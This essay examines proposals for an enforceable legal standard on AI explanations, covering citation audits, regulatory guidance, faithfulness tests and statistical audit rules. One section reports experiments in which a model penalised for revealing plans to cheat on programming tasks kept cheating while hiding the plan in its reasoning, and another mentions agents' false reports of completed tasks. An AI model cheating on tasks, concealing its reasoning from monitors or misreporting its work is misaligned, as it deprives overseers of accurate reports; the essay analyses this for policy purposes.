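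A reader can check a cited source and still be misled, because the source itself may be wrong. GPTZero's chief executive, Edward Tian, warns of "secondary hallucinations", in which people and AI systems repeat false claims from reports by well-known firms. While KPMG's report was online, an assistant could have cited it for a false claim about AI at Swiss Federal Railways. A user who checked the citation would have found the claim in the report, and would have had to ask the railway to learn that it was false.

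## An enforceable standard of explanation: the proposal and the objections

Few readers will contact a Swiss railway to check a footnote. An alternative is to make companies responsible for the checking, through a legal standard that an AI product's citations, reasons and reports must meet. The argument for one goes like this:

1. Explanations that look alike mean different things in different products.
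2. Non-expert users can't tell a faithful explanation from one that is only plausible.
3. Existing duties show that the law can require reasons and hold someone responsible for them.
4. Lawmakers should therefore set a minimum standard for AI explanations and enforce it.

There is good evidence that products differ. The audits of AI search found that some models' citations were supported far more often than others', and one product may display a reasoning chain while another displays a summary. The tests on readers also support the claim about users, although clickable sources helped people reject wrong answers.

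The comparison with existing duties is weaker. A lender can look up the points on its scorecard, and a lawyer can open the case she cites. Neither has to establish what happened inside a language model, so these duties show only that the law can require reasons that somebody can check. The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that a standard would help users more than spending the same money on making answers more accurate. Most of the objections challenge that assumption.

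Advocates usually ask for part of such a standard. In *Managing explanations* (2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper that gives their own views, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues want financial regulators to make banks and insurers set explainability standards that rise with the risk of each use. They would still let a bank use a complex model that fell slightly short, if it clearly outperformed simpler ones and the bank added safeguards such as stability tests, human oversight and an automatic cut-off. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) proposes requiring the four properties in its title for high-stakes decisions. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of AI hiring tools, treats the accuracy of a tool's reported assessments as a matter of legal compliance wherever applicants may be owed an explanation. These proposals mostly concern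 decisions with serious consequences for someone, so applying them to an assistant that answers a question about a deposit would extend their scope.

### Guidance from the ICO, NIST and IEEE

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science, wrote guidance on explaining AI decisions. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* describes six types of explanation. Suppose a letting agency's software rejects the tenant's application for her next flat. A *rationale* explanation would give her the reasons in plain language, a *data* explanation would list the information the software used, and a *responsibility* explanation would name whom to ask for a human review. The other three types cover fairness, safety and performance, and the decision's impact. The reasons should help her challenge the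 decision or change something before she applies again.

None of this binds the letting agency. The ICO's *Part 1 The basics of explaining AI* describes its guidance as good practice, not a statutory code. However, regulations in force since 12 May 2026 oblige the Information Commissioner to write a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, according to Arnold & Porter's *UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). The law firm expects the code to take effect in 2027. Courts will have to take it into account, and breaches of the underlying data protection law carry fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Because the code deals with personal data, it should apply to the letting agency's refusal, but it will probably do little about an assistant that gets a legal deadline wrong.

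*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) sets out proposals from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency that develops measurements. An explainable system should give evidence or reasons that its audience can understand and that correctly reflect how it produced its output. It should operate only where it was designed to and when it is sufficiently confident in its output. These principles have no legal force.

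The requirement that an explanation reflect the system's process is a requirement of faithfulness, which Phillips and colleagues distinguish from the correctness of the output. They wrote in 2021 that researchers were still developing ways to measure faithfulness. The requirement to give evidence sets no standard for the quality of that evidence, so even a link to an irrelevant page would meet it. As worded, none of the principles requires that a reader be able to use the explanation to catch a wrong answer.

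The engineering association IEEE went further towards something an assessor can test. Its standard 7001-2021, which IEEE (2021) lists as active, is voluntary unless a contract or a law makes it binding, and IEEE includes chatbots in its scope. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe the draft they wrote. It scores a system from 0 to 5 separately for five groups of people. For robots, two of the scales look roughly like this:

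| Level | End users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A user manual | A recording of the robot's surroundings |
| 2 | An interactive guide or simulation | A timed log of sensor inputs, commands and movements |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | A log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | A "what would you do if…?" function | A log that also records reasons for those decisions |
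| 5 | Not defined | Tools for viewing the log |

A system complies if it reaches level 1 for one group, although Winfield and colleagues warn that it would be misleading to call such a system "compliant" without giving its separate scores. The assessor decides whether each feature is present. Almost any chatbot will answer "why did you just do that?", and the answer may be invented. The draft defines transparency as *honest* information relevant to the causes of an action, so an invented answer should fail, but the levels include no way to detect one.

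### What a standard would have to specify

A law would first have to specify which actions it covers, since some, such as writing a birthday poem, need no explanation. A sensible list would include answers about law, health and money, decisions about a person, and tool operations that spend money or delete data. For these, the product would have to show how each explanation was produced, for example whether software added the citations after the answer was complete, and whether the displayed reasoning is the model's reasoning chain, a summary of it or an account written later. This disclosure would cost little and wouldn't depend on new research.

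The law would then need a test for each claim that an explanation makes:

| What the product tells the user | How an auditor can test it | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| The cited page supports this statement | Read the page for a random sample of citations | The answers and links |
| The answer came from this passage | Change a fact in the passage and rerun the model | Control of the retrieved text |
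| This reasoning led to the answer | Add an influence, then count how many of the changed answers acknowledge it | The reasoning chains |
| This summary reflects the chain | Count how many of the chain's decisive reasons the summary keeps | The chains and summaries |
| The agent did the task | Compare the closing report with the log and the result | The action log |
| The decision would change if this fact changed | Change the fact and rerun the decision | The system that decides |

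Outsiders can already test whether a cited page supports the statement it is cited for. The other tests usually require the company's cooperation, so a standard that gave auditors no right of access would cover little more than citations.

Rerunning the decision can expose a fault that checking the reasons misses. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives the example of a family that applies for US public housing. Its assets exceed the limit and it owns a suitable home, and either fact alone disqualifies it. A small Google model explained the refusal by citing only the assets. That reason is true, but if the family brought its assets under the limit and reapplied, the home would still disqualify it.

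To state this generally, let *R*₁, *R*₂ and so on be the reasons for a refusal, each a set of facts that is enough for a refusal by itself, and let *C* be the facts that the explanation cites. If the applicant keeps asking for the same thing, changing the cited facts can reverse the decision only if

*C* ∩ *R*ᵢ ≠ ∅ for every *i*

In words, the explanation has to include at least one fact from every reason. Here *R*₁ is {assets} and *R*₂ is {home}, so an explanation that cites only {assets} includes nothing from *R*₂.

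Arunkumar V had 20 models explain refusals under seven sets of rules, covering US benefits and software permissions. When several reasons applied, 37% of the explanations that gave at least one reason in full would still have left a person who acted on them with a refusal. Checking whether the stated reasons were correct identified these explanations no better than chance. Asking a strong model whether acting on the explanation would work identified them much better. The five commercial models cited enough facts in 92 to 99% of cases, but they were given the complete rules. The measure is also lenient, because it passes an explanation if some change to the cited facts would work, even if the explanation doesn't say which change.

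Finally, the standard needs a threshold for each test and a remedy for the user. The threshold should be stricter for a dose of medicine than for an opening time. The remedy could be a correction, a review by someone with authority to change the decision, or compensation for a loss. A fine paid to a regulator would not compensate the tenant for the rent she lost. She would also need proof of what the assistant told her, so the company would have to keep the answer and the passages behind it for some time.

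### An audit of 400 citations

Suppose the law says that at most 5% of a product's citations on housing law may lack support. An auditor draws 400 at random and finds that 12 are unsupported, or 3%. The rate for all the product's citations could be higher or lower. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for the range of plausible rates, is

( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* )

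where *p* is the rate in the sample, *n* is the sample size and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With *p* = 0.03 and *n* = 400, the interval runs from about 1.7% to 5.2%. Its upper end is above 5%, so the auditor can't certify the product, although she hasn't shown that it breaks the rule either. If she had found 11 unsupported citations, the upper end would have been 4.9% and the product would have passed. It would also have passed with 24 in a sample of 800, which gives an interval of 2.0 to 4.4%.

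The law has to fix the statistical rule in advance, because the choice of rule can decide the result. If the auditor needs 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 5%, and doesn't need a lower limit, *z* falls to 1.645 and the upper limit to 4.7%, so the same 12 failures would count as a pass.

Mistakes in judging the citations could matter more than the size of the sample. An AI judge that wrongly fails 5% of sound citations would report a failure rate of about 5% for a perfect product. A person should therefore check a sample of the passes and every failure, which is easy when there are only a dozen or so failures. The 400 citations should also come from many answers, since citations in one answer may fail together. The company shouldn't choose the questions. The auditor also needs to count important statements that have no source, because a company could otherwise pass by citing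 less.

A 5% limit would be very demanding. No leading commercial model in the two audits of AI search and research reports had a failure rate below 12%, though the audits' questions were harder than most. A regulator could first require companies to publish their measured failure rates, and later set limits for narrow products such as legal research tools, where the company controls the sources.

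### Faithfulness in a single case

No auditor can look at one answer and establish what produced it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues write that techniques for explaining complex models can produce explanations that misrepresent the model or change drastically after a small change in the input, and that there is no accepted way to measure whether the explanations are correct. *Can AI Judge You?* avoids the problem by checking only whether the stated reasons are consistent with the applicant's CV and the permissions in force.

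Product standards usually deal with this kind of uncertainty by testing samples. A crash test doesn't show what will happen to a particular car, but it gives buyers some information about the model. Sampling works well enough for checking whether pages support statements and whether agents did what they reported. It works less well for checking where an answer came from, because the substitution test mostly covers dates and other numbers.

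For reasoning chains, the objection succeeds for now. Young's faithfulness rates changed with the grading method, so a company near a legal threshold could pass or fail depending on the grader. That is a good reason not to set a threshold yet, but a regulator could still stop companies from advertising a chain as the real basis of an answer when they haven't tested whether it is.

### Training models to write approved reasoning

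OpenAI reported experiments in 2025 in which it penalised a model during training whenever its reasoning chain revealed a plan to cheat on programming tasks. The model went on cheating, but its chains stopped revealing the plan. A law that punished companies for what their models' chains contain would give every developer a reason to train models this way.

The safest response is to let auditors read the reasoning chains but not make a pass depend on their content. A rule that chains must acknowledge a minimum share of planted hints, for example, could lead companies to train models to mention possible hints whether or not the hints affected the answer. Auditors would notice this only if they also included questions with no hint. Penalising unsupported citations and false reports of completed tasks is less risky, because auditors compare these with a page or log that the model didn't write.

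### Explanations that become a formality

Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued in 2017 that a right to an explanation may appear to protect people while doing little for them, because most lack the time, money and expertise to use it. The tenant's letter about her income would look like compliance in the lender's files, even though it gave the wrong reason.

Some people don't know there is anything to explain. Arnold & Porter describe ICO research which found that many employers using automated recruitment tools were probably making decisions without meaningful human involvement and without properly telling candidates. Several of these employers didn't realise or acknowledge it.

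A standard need not rely on individual complaints if auditors routinely test products. Proposing this means accepting much of Edwards and Veale's criticism, and they also favoured measures beyond individual rights, including certification. Auditors can also find patterns that no individual would see. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes comparing the explanations a model gives to different demographic groups, which requires no access to the model's internals. A company whose model gave minority applicants shorter or vaguer reasons could formally satisfy a duty to explain while treating those applicants worse.

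Routine audits need funding and a regulator that wants to carry them out. The CFPB's cuts to its examinations suggest that a standard could formally remain in place after regulators had largely stopped enforcing it.

ITPro's *Businesses blame lack of resources for not explaining AI decisions* reports that industry participants in discussions held by the ICO and the Turing Institute were generally confident that they could explain AI decisions technically, but raised concerns about cost, commercial secrecy and people gaming the system. Limiting the standard to high-stakes actions would reduce the cost. The risk of gaming depends on the decision. An applicant who pays off her credit cards to qualify for a loan is doing what the lender wants, but a criminal who learns what triggers a fraud check can avoid it. Companies could show their fraud rules to auditors in confidence instead of disclosing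 them to customers.

### People misreport their reasons too

In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose between four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason. Phillips and colleagues review later research with similar results, including experiments in which people gave reasons for choices they had never made. If a loan officer may be wrong about why she made a decision, it can seem unfair to demand a faithful explanation from software.

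But institutions don't rely only on what people report about their own thinking. A judge's written reasons matter because an appeal court can test them against the law and the evidence, whatever else influenced the judge. The research is therefore a better reason to ask models, like people, for grounds that someone else can check than to excuse models from tests of faithfulness. Nobody can make the loan officer forget an application and decide again with one fact changed, but an engineer can do that with a model. A model may also repeat a hidden error in a million conversations.

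### Testing outcomes, allowing appeals and using simpler models

A regulator could ignore explanations and test whether answers are right. If an assistant answers 970 of 1,000 housing questions correctly, the tenant probably learns more from that figure than from any reasoning chain. She can't learn from it whether her own answer is one of the 30 wrong ones, but she might if she opens a link to the statute. Outcome tests are better for deciding whether a company should sell the product at all, and explanations are useful for catching some of the remaining errors.

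An appeal can correct a wrong decision even if nobody learns what caused it, but it works best when the person knows what to dispute. An applicant who learns that the lender recorded someone else's debt as hers can prove the mistake. Without that information, she can say only that the refusal seems wrong. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) therefore asks that an explanation contain enough information for people to verify it and to support an objection. When an assistant gives someone a wrong deadline, that person has nothing to appeal because nobody has made a decision about them.

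The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has made perhaps the best case against explaining complex models. She argued in 2019 that institutions making high-stakes decisions should use models that people can follow directly, because an explanation produced afterwards for an opaque model can misrepresent how it works. In her view, the simpler model is often just as accurate when the data is well organised, as credit records are. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that regulators could require developers to justify choosing a complex model over a simple one, which seems a reasonable rule for lenders, insurers and benefits offices.

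A scorecard can't answer open questions in ordinary language, but a system can use a language model for the text and a simpler method for the decision. VERDICT, described in *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales*, matches patients to clinical trials this way. The language model turns text into an explicit representation, and separate formal reasoning uses that representation, so a user can trace a step and correct it. The language model may still misread a medical record, but a clinician has a chance of seeing where.

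Something similar would suit the tenant. A housing agency could publish a table of each state's deposit deadline and the date the law last changed, and software could copy the deadline from it. The assistant would still have to choose the right row, but the tenant could check the choice because she knows which state she lives in.
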